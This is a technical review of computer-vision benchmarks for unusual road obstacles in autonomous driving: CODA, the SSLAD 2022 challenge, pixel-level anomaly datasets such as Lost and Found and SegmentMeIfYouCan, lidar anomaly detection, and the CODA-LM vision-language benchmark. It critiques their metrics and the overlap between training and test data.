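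The limit of ten boxes can also lower the recall of a detector that is rightly confident about ordinary cars, because in a busy street boxes on those cars can fill all ten places. The effect is extreme when only one box counts. A perfect detector that placed its one box on a corner case in every image would find 1,500 of the 5,937 objects, or 25%. The BDD100K RetinaNet has an AR of 0.1 under this rule, so its most confident box is almost never on a corner case, which is reasonable when an ordinary car is directly ahead.

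Proposing more boxes doesn't always raise a detector's score. Faster R-CNN's region proposal network, the part that suggests where objects might be, proposes 1,000 boxes per image but has an AR of only 8.1 when trained on SODA10M. Li and colleagues conclude that learning class names may make a detector more robust. But the COCO version of AR normally counts only the top 100 boxes, so most of the 1,000 probably didn't count toward the score.

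### A better score at home doesn't predict a better score on CODA

The next table compares each detector's AP on its own dataset (first number) with its AR on CORNER (second number).

| Detector | SODA10M | BDD100K | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse R-CNN | 31.2 / 6.4 | 26.7 / 9.8 | 38.8 / 10.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 31.8 / 7.2 | 28.5 / 9.0 | 40.4 / 7.3 |
| RetinaNet | 34.0 / 11.9 | 28.6 / 12.8 | 39.7 / 8.4 |
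| Faster R-CNN | 36.7 / 6.8 | 31.0 / 10.7 | 40.9 / 6.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 39.4 / 8.3 | 32.4 / 10.4 | 42.6 / 6.6 |
| Cascade R-CNN with Swin | 41.1 / 8.2 | 34.5 / 9.9 | 44.2 / 5.4 |

For detectors trained on Waymo, the ranking by AP on Waymo is the exact reverse of the ranking by AR on CODA. A possible explanation is that training treats everything without a label as background, and a more accurate detector learns this more thoroughly. For detectors trained on SODA10M and BDD100K, the rank correlations between AP on their own dataset and AR on CODA are positive, at about 0.5 and 0.4, which could easily be chance with six detectors. The reversal on Waymo also disappears if the detectors are ranked by their AR on Waymo instead of their AP.

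So these results give no reason to expect that a detector with a higher score on an ordinary benchmark will also score higher on CODA. Taori and colleagues found a different pattern for image classifiers, whose accuracy on the original test predicted their accuracy on a new one almost perfectly, but the new test contained the same classes as the original.

Li and colleagues are more optimistic because Cascade R-CNN beats Faster R-CNN on all three datasets used for training and also, "in general", on CODA. On CORNER, however, Cascade R-CNN leads only when the detectors are trained on SODA10M. Faster R-CNN is slightly ahead when they are trained on BDD100K or Waymo.

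### The open-world detector ORE

ORE extends Faster R-CNN so that it can label a box "unknown". It combines the network's class scores for a region into one number, the energy, which should differ between known and unknown objects. It then fits one curve to the energies of known objects and another to those of unknown objects, and labels each new region according to which curve better fits its energy.

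ORE scores 8.3 on CORNER, which is higher than Faster R-CNN's 6.8 but only equal to the score of Cascade R-CNN, which can't report unknown objects. On NOVEL, where only its "unknown" boxes count, ORE scores 3.4 overall and 2.0 on the ONCE images alone. Its COMMON score of 18.5 is the lowest of any detector in the study. So ORE boxes somewhat more of the corner cases than Faster R-CNN does, but it rarely labels the novel ones as unknown.

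Li and colleagues give two accounts of how they fitted ORE's energy curves. According to the main text, they used SODA10M's validation images. According to the supplement, they used those images and "the whole CODA", which was also the test set. The supplement's account is more plausible, because SODA10M labels only the six common classes and so provides no labelled examples of unknown objects. If it is correct, ORE learned to separate known from unknown objects using the test images and their labels, and a fair test would probably have given a score lower than 3.4.

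ORE's AP of 49.2 on SODA10M is also odd. It is 12.5 points above that of Faster R-CNN, which ORE extends, and there was no reason to expect so large a gain from a method for finding unknown objects. The team trained ORE with different software from the other detectors, so the two scores may not be comparable.

### One labelled example per class

CODA can also test how well a detector learns new classes from few examples. Li and colleagues gave two few-shot methods, FsDet and DeFRCN, one labelled example of each of CODA's 34 classes and repeated the experiment five times. When the detector had to name each object correctly, FsDet had an AR of 4.9 and DeFRCN 6.7. When any name counted, FsDet had an AR of 4.2 and DeFRCN 4.5.

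The more lenient rule gives lower scores, probably because the two scores are averaged differently. The first score gives each class the same weight, so a rare class with a few large, easy objects can raise it. The second pools all objects, most of which are cones, barriers and similar equipment.

Both class-agnostic scores are below 5.4, the lowest CORNER score of any closed-world detector, even though those detectors had no examples from CODA. One example per class is clearly too few for these methods. Later in 2022, competitors trained on thousands of CODA images, which gave a clearer idea of how many examples would be enough.

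### The SSLAD 2022 challenge

SSLAD, a workshop on self-supervised learning for driving, ran a corner-case competition on the larger CODA2022 set. According to SSLAD's *Challenges* page, entrants could train on SODA10M, ONCE and ImageNet. The ranking used the sum of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

- AP on the common classes, which now included buses.
- AP on all objects, class-agnostic.
- AR on all objects, class-agnostic.
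- AR on corner cases only, class-agnostic.

AP makes more sense on CODA2022 than on the original images, because CODA2022 also has boxes for ordinary cars and pedestrians. But only the last of the four scores is specific to corner cases, and a team could gain just as much by detecting ordinary traffic better. SSLAD (2022) limited each entrant to ten submissions on the test images, which made it harder to tune a detector to them by trial and error.

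| Place | Sum | AP, common | AP, all | AR, all | AR, corner cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Meituan) | 3.09 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 2 (Xidian University) | 3.06 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 3 (Fudan University and partners) | 2.83 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

An AR of 0.80 on corner cases equals 80 on the scale used in the earlier tables, more than six times the 12.8 in the original paper from the same year. The score is higher mainly because the organizers let everyone train on the validation half of CODA2022, which has 4,884 labelled images. Zhao, Duan and colleagues report the winning team's results with and without those labels in *1st Place Solution for SSLAD Challenge 2022*.

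| Training step | Sum, validation | Sum, test |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN on 5,000 labelled SODA10M images | 1.64 | |
| More varied image edits in training | 1.77 | |
| Self-training on 100,000 unlabelled images | 1.93 | |
| Self-training on ten million, with 10,000 labelled | 2.07 | |
| Novel objects from an open-world detector, filtered with lidar | 2.33 | |
| "Tram" renamed "bus" | 2.46 | 2.40 |
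| Training on CODA's labelled validation images | | 3.07 |
| More self-training on images with novel objects | | 3.09 |

The CODA labels raised the test score by 0.67. The last round of self-training, which added 400,000 automatically labelled images, raised it by 0.02. CODA2022 uses the label "bus" for what SODA10M calls a tram, and renaming that class raised the score by 0.13, half as much as the whole procedure for finding novel objects. This is another labelling difference that looks like a detection failure.

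The objects in CODA2022 are visible enough for a camera-only detector to find most of them once it has trained on a few thousand similar images. The 12.8 in 2022 was therefore due to a lack of training examples, at least for the classes in the validation images. In dense fog, by contrast, most of the lidar signal was missing, and more training recovered little.

The competition gives much weaker evidence about objects that are completely new. The test half has 14 classes that the validation half lacks, but the top three teams report no separate score for them. The closest substitute is a comparison in the second-placed entry, *Learn to Detect Corner Case with Semi-supervised Learning*, by Lu, Yang and colleagues. Their system scored 3.35 on 800 images held out from the validation half and 3.06 on the test half. The new classes may explain some of the drop, but the team also chose its settings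 on the 800 images, which could have raised the first score.

Lu and colleagues trained a large, accurate detector as a teacher and used its predictions on 10,000 SODA10M images as labels for a smaller, faster student. They chose a student of a different design because models of similar design tend to make the same mistakes. Both models put all novel objects in a single class called "corner". Such a detector learns what CODA's unusual objects have in common and might recognize a new one, but a planner can't use its output to distinguish a dog from a concrete block.

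Novel objects that pose no obstacle have no boxes in CODA2022, so a detector can learn from an unlabelled cone on the pavement that cones are background. The third-placed team, Xu, Ye and colleagues in *SDGDet*, had to deal with these gaps. They scored 2.63 when they trained directly on the validation images. They then used this detector to label novel objects in SODA10M, trained on both the validation and SODA10M images, and reached 2.80. Combining three models gave 2.83. They had earlier added about twelve ImageNet classes of things that might appear on a road, which raised their validation score by about 0.1.

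Another overlap between training and test data may have raised the winning score. Most of CODA2022 comes from SODA10M, and Zhao and colleagues trained their network on SODA10M's ten million unlabelled images. Unless someone had removed the test images first, the network had already processed some of them, though without human labels.

### Detectors that take class names as text

Open-vocabulary detectors can find unusual objects without labelled examples from driving. They learn from large collections of images and text, then look for whatever class names a user lists. An engineer could type "dog, stroller, traffic cone" and get boxes for all three. However, nobody can list everything that might lie on a road. If the user prompts the detector with CODA's own list of classes, the test no longer contains any unknown classes.

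Lin, Wang and Tang (2024), in *Training-Free Open-Ended Object Detection and Segmentation via Attention as Prompts*, proposed a system called VL-SAM that makes its own list. It works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model with 17 billion parameters describes the image and lists the objects in it.
2. For each object name, the system extracts an attention map, which shows how strongly the model drew on each part of the image when it wrote that word.
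3. It picks one point where attention is high and one where it is low.
4. SAM, a general segmentation model, outlines the object at the first point and excludes the second. The system then repeats the last two steps to refine the outline.

These are their results on CODA:

| Method | AR |
|---|---|
| Region proposal network | 10.6 |
| LLaVA-Grounding (writes its own object names) | 18.4 |
| VL-SAM | 40.1 |
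| SAM with the true boxes as input | 54.1 |

The open-vocabulary detectors that Lin and colleagues tested all scored between the scores in the first two rows, so prompting with class names improved only modestly on the 2022 results. The proposal network's score of 10.6 matches what Li and colleagues reported for a proposal network trained on BDD100K, so the two studies probably used the same images and evaluation rules.

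VL-SAM's score is three times the best one from 2022. The last row shows that SAM, its segmentation model, reaches 54.1 when given the exact location of every object, so VL-SAM gets about three quarters of the score possible with that model. SAM doesn't score higher because the boxes around its outlines differ slightly from the ones the annotators drew. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the same test gives 94.1, so an AR in the 50s can mean that a system has found nearly everything.

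A high AR can again come from drawing many boxes. VL-SAM processes the whole image and its four quarters separately, prompts its vision-language model with ten different questions about the scene, and merges the answers, which gives it many chances to detect each object. Running a 17-billion-parameter model that many times per frame is also far from practical in a moving car. The vision-language model was very probably trained on pictures of cones, dogs and barriers, so these objects are not novel to it in the way they were to a detector trained only on SODA10M.

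No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to test an open-vocabulary detector on CODA under the 2022 rules. Lin and Wang (2025), in *VL-SAM-V2*, combined VL-SAM with such a detector but reported their main results on LVIS, a set of everyday photographs with 1,203 classes. The larger version's AP on rare classes drops from 47.2 with LVIS's class names as input to 30.5 without them. With the names, the detector alone scores 45.1 on rare classes, 2.1 points below the combination.

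Other work uses CODA with different measures. *3DRealCar* (2024), which presents a collection of 3D scans of real cars, reports that adding simulated corner-case scenes to the training data, from 500 up to 5,000, raised the AP of a small YOLOv8 detector on CODA's test images from 26.1 to 38.6. This AP is measured at a single lenient threshold, so it can't be compared with an AR of 12.8 or 40.1. The winning team from 2022 continued its work on unlabelled data, and *ECCV 2024 W-CODA* (2025) lists a later paper by the team among the contributions to a 2024 workshop on corner cases in driving.

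### Are a quarter of CODA's images foggy?

Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used CODA as a source of bad-weather images in *VLM-C4L*. They used CLIP to compare each image with keywords for fog and for glare, which they call light pollution. CLIP classified 2,509 images as foggy and 1,202 as affected by glare. They then trained two detectors on part of each set and tested them on the rest.

There are too many of these images to fit in CODA's original 1,500, so they must come from CODA2022, which would mean that 26% of its 9,768 images are foggy. That share is hard to believe. CODA's only weather tags are sunny, cloudy and rainy, so they can't confirm how many images show fog, but 22% of the original images are tagged cloudy and 4% rainy. If CODA2022 has a similar mix, nearly every image not tagged sunny would have to show fog.

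Two other driving datasets contain little fog. About 2% of the frames from the winter drives for Seeing Through Fog were foggy, even though the team sought out bad weather, and BDD100K's validation set has 13 foggy images. CODA may contain more because haze is common in some Chinese cities, but it is more likely that CLIP matched "fog" to grey skies and low contrast in most of the 2,509 images. CLIP gives every image some similarity to "fog", so the size of the set depends on the cutoff. Hu and colleagues say they checked the images by hand, but they give no visibility limit or other rule for what counts as fog.

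The detection scores are also consistent with mild conditions. Before any training on CODA, their Waymo-trained Sparse R-CNN scored an AR of 29.8 on the "foggy" images. Li and colleagues' Waymo-trained Sparse R-CNN scored 29.5 on the COMMON metric across all of CODA. The two tests may cover different objects, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Still, these scores give no sign that fog made detection harder.

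Training then raised the scores considerably. The table shows Sparse R-CNN's AP at each stage. For the "balanced split", the team used CLIP's confidence to spread clear and doubtful examples evenly across the training, validation and test images.

| Training on the selected CODA images | Glare | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 16.7 |
| Random split | 20.4 | 22.4 |
| Random split, with edited copies of the images | 29.7 | 27.3 |
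| Balanced split, with edited copies | 32.5 | 30.7 |

Hu and colleagues also replayed 10,000 Waymo images during this training to preserve the detector's accuracy on Waymo. This seems to work, since its AP there fell by only 1.7 points. It is less clear how much CLIP's split contributes. More than half of the improvement under glare comes from the edited copies. A different split also puts different images in the test set, so the last two rows may not be comparable.

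The larger difficulty is that training on any CODA images also teaches a detector CODA's cameras, streets and labelling. The SSLAD winners gained 0.67 from CODA's labels without selecting images for weather. To show that their detector had learned to cope with fog, Hu and colleagues would have needed to train a second detector on about 1,000 clear CODA images, the same number as in their fog training set, and test it on the foggy ones. Without that comparison, the 14-point gain in "fog" may come mostly from training on CODA images of any kind.

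## Unknown obstacles marked pixel by pixel: Lost and Found, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

The original version of CODA has boxes only around unusual objects, so its main score barely reflects false alarms. Other datasets mark unknown obstacles pixel by pixel and label at least the road around them, so false alarms can be counted. These datasets test anomaly segmentation, in which a model scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to none of the training classes, usually the 19 classes of Cityscapes. Pixels that score above a threshold make up the predicted obstacle, which the model doesn't have to name.

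A mask also describes the obstacle's shape better than a box. A ladder lying diagonally across a lane fills only a small part of its box, and the box doesn't show where the road is clear. But most of these masks have no class label, so they can't test whether a model can distinguish a dog from a brick.

The datasets also define unknown objects more strictly than CODA does. In anomaly segmentation, the test objects should be absent from the model's training data. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) object in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* that some of CODA's cones and barriers may appear in that data.

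### Placed, pasted, rendered or photographed

| Dataset | Source of the obstacles | Test images | Share of pixels on obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | Placed on real roads | 1,068 | 0.12% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | The same, with new labels | 275 | 0.23% |
| Fishyscapes Static | Pasted into Cityscapes images | 1,000 | About 2% |
| StreetHazards | Rendered in a simulator | 1,500 | – |
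| BDD-Anomaly | Three classes from BDD100K | 810 | 0.83% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Photographs from the web | 100 | 13.8% |
| RoadObstacle21 | Placed on real roads | 327 | 0.12% |

For *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) put pallets, balls, tyres and other objects on German streets and drove towards them with a stereo camera. They counted 37 types of obstacle, although later papers count 42 or 9. The average obstacle covers 0.08% of the image, or about 1,700 pixels. The labels cover only the obstacles and the free road, and most obstacles look very different from asphalt. A method that flags any change of texture on the road can therefore do well without recognising anything as unknown. The dataset also counts children and bicycles as obstacles, although both appear in Cityscapes.

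Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, removed those scenes and labelled the buildings and other background, so that false alarms there count too. They also made test images by pasting cows, sofas, aeroplanes and other objects into Cityscapes scenes. Pasting gives full control over the objects, but it can leave traces such as hard edges or the wrong colours, and a method may detect these instead of the object.

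One method, which measures how unusual a network's internal features are, seems to have relied on signs of pasting to find the objects added to Fishyscapes images. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved the pasting by matching colours better and adding blur and camera noise, and the method's average precision fell from 78.9 to 41.9. Simple methods based on the network's output scored about the same as before, so the new objects were probably not much harder to detect in themselves. On the real obstacles of Lost and Found, the feature-based method scored 4.3.

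StreetHazards avoids cut edges around its obstacles because one renderer draws both the street and the obstacle. Nekrasov and colleagues criticise the unrealistic sizes of its objects, which could make some of them easy to find. BDD-Anomaly, the companion dataset to StreetHazards, uses real images and treats three ordinary classes as unknown, so few that a developer can easily tune a method to them.

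*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) adds variety with RoadAnomaly21, a dataset with 26 kinds of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the image. People who photograph an animal on a road tend to make it the subject of the picture, and single objects in the dataset fill up to 40% of the image, which makes them easier to find. A model pretrained on web images may also have been trained on some of these photographs.

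RoadObstacle21 has 31 kinds of obstacle, including tree stumps, sleighs and stuffed toys. Methods are scored only on the road area, so one can succeed by learning what road looks like and flagging everything else. This is arguably the skill a car needs most, though it is narrower than recognising unknown objects in general.

### Average precision and false positives at 95% recall

The main measure is average precision (AP), this time over pixels instead of boxes.

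The other common measure is the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). It is the share of non-obstacle pixels that the model flags at the threshold where it flags 95% of obstacle pixels.

An FPR95 of 5% sounds good but isn't. Suppose an image of 2.1 million pixels has one obstacle of 2,000 pixels. At 95% recall, the model flags 1,900 obstacle pixels. It also flags 5% of the other 2,098,000, or about 105,000, so its precision is

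$$\frac{1{,}900}{1{,}900 + 104{,}900} \approx 1.8\%$$

More than 98% of the flagged area is a false alarm. FPR95 must be far below 1% for most of the flagged area to be obstacle.

AP depends heavily on how much of the image the obstacles fill, because a model that scores pixels at random has an AP equal to the obstacles' share of the scored pixels. That share is about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 and 0.3% on RoadObstacle21, so an AP of 28% is twice the chance level on RoadAnomaly21 but more than 90 times chance on RoadObstacle21.

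### Counting obstacles instead of pixels

Suppose a cow covers 100,000 pixels and a brick farther away covers 1,000. A model that finds only the cow has a pixel recall of 99% but misses half the obstacles. For this reason, Pinggera and colleagues added a measure that gives each object equal weight.

Chan and colleagues score connected regions of obstacle pixels. For a true region $k$, let $\hat{K}(k)$ be all the predicted regions that touch it, and $A(k)$ the pixels of the other true regions. The adjusted IoU is

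$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat{K}(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat{K}(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

Removing $A(k)$ means that one prediction covering two neighbouring obstacles incurs no penalty for merging them. A region counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as false if too little of it lies on real obstacles. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FN + FP}$$

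The final score averages F1 over thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

A method can have a high pixel-level score and still miss many obstacles. On RoadObstacle21, the best method of 2021 had a pixel-level AP of 85.1, but at an sIoU threshold of 0.5 it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and produced 158 false regions. Some of the misses were partial detections, but even at a threshold of 0.25 it missed 136 obstacles.

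The default procedure also picks the pixel threshold that gives the best F1 on the test labels. A car on the road has no such labels, so its results could be worse.

### Uncertainty in the segmentation output

The simplest methods need only an ordinary segmentation network. For each pixel, the network calculates one number $z_k$ per class and turns these into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

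The anomaly score can be the entropy of the class probabilities $p_k$, or $1 - \max_k p_k$, which is high when no class has a high probability.

The network's class probabilities must add up to 1, so it cannot output "none of these". If an unfamiliar object resembles one class much more than the others, the network can assign it that class with high confidence, as in an example from Blum and colleagues where a tiger is labeled "person". Training several networks and measuring their disagreement doesn't reliably help, since they can all make the same confident mistake.

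Newer networks predict whole masks, each with a class, instead of classifying every pixel separately. RbA ("rejected by all") gives a high score to pixels that none of the masks includes. Mask-based methods tend to produce more complete outlines. The 2025 method in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation*, which scores pixels individually, flags an unknown trailer but misses parts of it, including the tyres, because similar parts occur on vehicles in Cityscapes.

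### Training with pasted outliers

The other main approach gives the network examples of the unknown. Researchers take objects from another collection, such as COCO, often paste them into street scenes, and train the network to give their pixels high anomaly scores. The maximized-entropy method trains for equal probabilities on outlier pixels. With $K$ classes, it adds the loss

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k$$

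which is smallest when every $p_k$ is $1/K$. The network still trains on ordinary pixels as before.

Chan and colleagues compared methods of both kinds. They also tested image resynthesis and road inpainting, which reconstruct the scene or the road and compare the result with the original.

| Method | Outliers in training | RoadAnomaly21: AP | F1 | RoadObstacle21: AP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
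| Maximum softmax probability | No | 28.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 6.9 |
| Ensemble | No | 17.7 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Image resynthesis | No | 52.3 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | No | – | – | 52.6 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost (resynthesis and uncertainty) | Yes | 56.4 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 40.4 |
| Maximized entropy | Yes | 85.5 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 54.2 |

Training with outliers clearly helps, but it makes the test a weaker measure of how a model handles unknown objects. For example, COCO contains cows, dogs and horses, and an animal on the road is a typical anomaly in RoadAnomaly21. Blum and colleagues point out that a benchmark with public outliers can't distinguish a method that detects unfamiliar objects in general from a classifier trained on those outliers. They therefore kept most of their test data hidden and planned to paste in new objects every three months.

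### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Scores for detecting Lost and Found's obstacles pixel by pixel have risen steeply. On Fishyscapes' validation images, scoring pixels by maximum softmax probability gives an AP of 5.6 and an FPR95 of 40.5%. RPL, a 2023 method, reached 70.6 and 2.5%, and *OoDDINO* (2025), which builds on RPL, reports 93.1 and 0.06%. *OoDDINO*'s figures for some older methods nearly match those of Chan and colleagues for the 100 public validation images, so it probably uses the same set. Anyone can tune a method on those public labels, so the result is weaker evidence than a score on hidden labels.

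Object-level scores remain lower. The method in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) has object-level scores of 49 to 60 on RoadAnomaly21 and 61 to 73 on RoadObstacle21. These are much higher than in 2021, but an AP above 90 still doesn't mean that a method finds nine obstacles in ten.

Outlier training may matter less than it used to. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks methods on RoadAnomaly, the 60-image predecessor of RoadAnomaly21. OoDDINO scores highest at 95.2, but cDNP, listed there as training-free, reaches 85.6.

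A system can also detect obstacles from geometry, without a list of object classes. The stereo method of Pinggera and colleagues tests whether a flat or an upright surface better fits each small patch of the scene. It could detect obstacles 5 cm tall at 20 metres, though it missed a low piece of timber. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) uses a single camera instead. It finds the road with SAM 2, a general segmentation model, and adds depth estimates from another pretrained model. The method involves no training on driving scenes or outliers.

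### Spotting the Unexpected: unknown obstacles in lidar

Camera datasets can't be used to test whether lidar software would label the same obstacles correctly. Nekrasov and colleagues therefore drove a car with a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras past buckets, chairs, surfboards and other objects. They staged 68 of the 70 sequences on quiet roads, with two people watching for traffic, and recorded the other two in normal driving. Annotators marked individual lidar points as familiar, anomalous or unlabelled. The test covers objects within 50 metres that have at least five lidar points on them.

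Only a few dozen of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan belong to an anomaly, an even smaller share than in images. Among the first methods, an ensemble of three networks had the best AP, at 5.2. RbA, which works well on images, scored 0.8. The networks often gave obstacles a familiar label with high confidence, and in one scan a chair was labeled as a vehicle.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a network with artificial outliers made from the road. Their program picks a patch of road, generates a smooth random pattern over it, and lifts the points where the pattern is highest. The bump becomes a training example of an unknown obstacle. A second component adjusts the anomaly scores for the network's bias towards common classes.

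This raised the test AP to 61.3 and cut FPR95 from the ensemble's 58% to 3.3%. The bumps made a large difference on the validation scans. Training on objects that existing labels leave out, such as bins and parking meters, gave an AP of only 2.1, while using bumps as the only outliers gave 67.1. The full method reached 74.2.

Li, Xiang and colleagues describe their test result as more than ten times the previous best. Their tables omit *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an earlier method from the same group that also used this dataset, so the improvement over all previous work may be smaller.

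The object-level results are also less impressive. The new method finds 25.6% of the test objects with an IoU of at least 0.5, slightly fewer than the 26.1% found by a simple baseline that uses the network's largest class value. However, it produces far fewer false objects, about 1.5 for every correct one compared with about 90 for the baseline, based on the published recall and recognition scores.

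### Separate modules for unknown objects and unfamiliar images

Most of these tests keep unknown objects separate from bad weather. Chan and colleagues left 85 images of night and extreme weather out of their experiments because the images differed too much from the training data. In a 2025 paper that defines corner cases by the density of the training data, Schmidt and colleagues tested both kinds of shift, with a separate module for each.

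The module for semantic shift scores pixels. It uses either U3HS, a convolutional network, or P2F, a transformer that predicts masks. Both estimate an amount of evidence $\kappa_k$ for each of $K$ classes and calculate the uncertainty as

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k \kappa_k}$$

With 19 classes, the uncertainty is 1 when the total evidence is 19 and 0.1 when it is 190. A pixel with little evidence for any class can therefore have high uncertainty, even if one class has more evidence than the rest.

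The module for covariate shift gives one score to the whole image. It averages the network's internal features over all positions into one list of numbers per image, and fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the lists from the Cityscapes training images. A new image counts as unfamiliar if its list falls where the mixture has low density.

Schmidt and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that the module rates a random shifted image as more unfamiliar than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. The module reached 99.9% on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow images, but also on A2D2, a driving dataset they chose as an example of a different location. The ACDC result may therefore reflect that dataset's camera and streets as much as its weather.

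Foggy Cityscapes is a better test because only the fog changes. The AUROC there was 67.8% at a visibility of 600 metres, 87.2% at 300 metres and 98.5% at 150 metres.

Averaging the pixel uncertainties over the image didn't work as a substitute. On ACDC, it gave an AUROC of 29.5% with U3HS and 44.9% with P2F, both worse than guessing. Average uncertainty was lower for many bad-weather images than for ordinary ones.

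### Adding fog to Lost and Found

Schmidt and colleagues combined the two shifts by adding the same artificial fog to Lost and Found, and they kept the original labels. The table gives the pixel scores for obstacles and the AUROC of the image-level module.

| | No fog | 600 m visibility | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3HS, AP | 55.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| U3HS, FPR95 | 26.1% | 45.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
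| P2F, AP | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| P2F, FPR95 | 16.8% | 16.0% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| Image-level module, AUROC | – | 60.5% | 70.3% | 88.2% |

Fog harms U3HS but raises P2F's AP by 3 points, possibly because it hides distant texture that would otherwise cause false alarms. The experiments don't test this explanation. The fog is fairly mild for nearby obstacles. At a visibility of 150 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps about two thirds of its contrast. The results therefore don't show how either network would perform in the dense fog of Seeing Through Fog, where visibility was below 100 metres.

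Schmidt and colleagues report that fog density correlates with U3HS's obstacle detection. Most of the AP loss and the whole rise in FPR95 come with the thinnest fog, so detection does not worsen steadily as fog thickens.

Recognising that an image is unfamiliar doesn't locate the obstacle in it. In the thinnest fog, U3HS's false positive rate rose from 26% to 45%, while the image-level module was only slightly better than guessing at recognising the fog. In the thickest fog, the module usually recognised the change, but P2F's AP was higher than in clear air. A car could use an image-level warning to slow down or hand over to the driver, but it would still need the pixel scores to steer around the obstacle.

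## Vision-language models on CODA's images: the CODA-LM benchmark

A planner could use a vision-language model to distinguish a dog from a brick ahead, which it can't do with only an obstacle mask or an "unknown" box. These models are trained on a huge range of images and text, most of it unrelated to driving, so they can name a wheelchair or a fallen ladder even if no driving dataset labels either.

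Chen, Li and colleagues tested this with CODA-LM, which adds text to CODA's images (*Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, 2024). Other researchers had already tried GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that accepts images, on some CODA scenes, but had to check every answer by hand. CODA-LM uses a second language model to grade the answers.

### Three tasks and their reference answers

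CODA-LM uses the 9,768 images of CODA2022 and keeps 500 of them for testing. It sets three tasks:

- **Scene description.** The model describes everything that affects how the car should drive, and explains why. The references cover vehicles, pedestrians and riders, signs, traffic lights, cones, barriers and other objects.
- **Boxed objects.** A red rectangle marks one corner case. The model says what it is and why it matters.
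- **Advice.** The model tells the driver what to do.

GPT-4V drafted the reference answers, and people corrected them. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4V for plain text, it tended to skip small obstacles or leave out why an object mattered, so they had it fill in a form with a list for each kind of object and then turn the form into prose. For the boxed objects, the image given to GPT-4V also showed each object's class name above its rectangle. GPT-4V wrote the advice last, using the image and the corrected descriptions.

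Annotators corrected the scene descriptions by merging, modifying and deleting entries. Chen and colleagues don't mention adding any, so some references may lack objects that GPT-4V missed. A model that mentions such an object can lose points, because the grading rules penalize anything that isn't in the reference.

### GPT-4 as the judge

The judge is a text-only version of GPT-4 that doesn't receive the image. It compares each answer with the reference and scores it from 1 to 10, and people then correct the judge's mistakes. Chen and colleagues multiply the average score by ten, so the lowest possible result is 10.

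An answer can contain real errors and still score highly. In one worked example from the judge's instructions, a scene description scores 8 out of 10 even though it omits a directional sign and puts a vehicle in the wrong position. In another, advice that calls a motorcyclist a "bicycle rider" also scores 8. A description that invents pedestrians and overlooks parked cars, riders, cones and a no-entry sign scores 2.

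These are some of the scores from 2024, all for models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Scene description | Boxed objects | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 11.6 | 15.9 | 10.0 |
| LLaVA1.5-7B | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| InternVL-V1-5-20B | 38.4 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| MiniCPM-V-2.5-8B | 41.1 | 57.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| CODA-VLM | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

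MiniGPT-v2 received the lowest possible score for every piece of advice. CODA-VLM, which Chen and colleagues built, has the highest score on boxed objects. It scores 16 points above InternVL-V1-5-20B and 21.4 points above GPT-4V. They report the lead over GPT-4V as "21.42%", but that is the difference in points, and the relative difference is 38%.

Scores for single classes are much less certain. Every model's score for traffic lights is a multiple of one ninth on the 10-point scale, so the test set probably has only nine boxed traffic lights.

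### What CODA-VLM learned from CODA-LM

CODA-VLM is an open model with 8 billion parameters that Chen and colleagues trained further on CODA-LM's training and validation sets, 9,268 images in all. The training took three hours on eight processors. They tested each step on 200 of the test images. Before this training, the model scored 15.8 for scene description and 29.2 for advice. Training on CODA-LM's answers alone raised these scores to 53.4 and 60.8. Adapting the image encoder and using finer image detail raised them further to 56.0 and 61.4.

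So nearly all of the improvement came from training on CODA's own images, as in the SSLAD challenge. After that training, the test images are hardly a shift for the model, because they come from the same collection as the training images. CODA-VLM has probably also trained on most of the 14 classes that CODA2022 reserved for its test half, because CODA-LM's validation set appears to come from that half.

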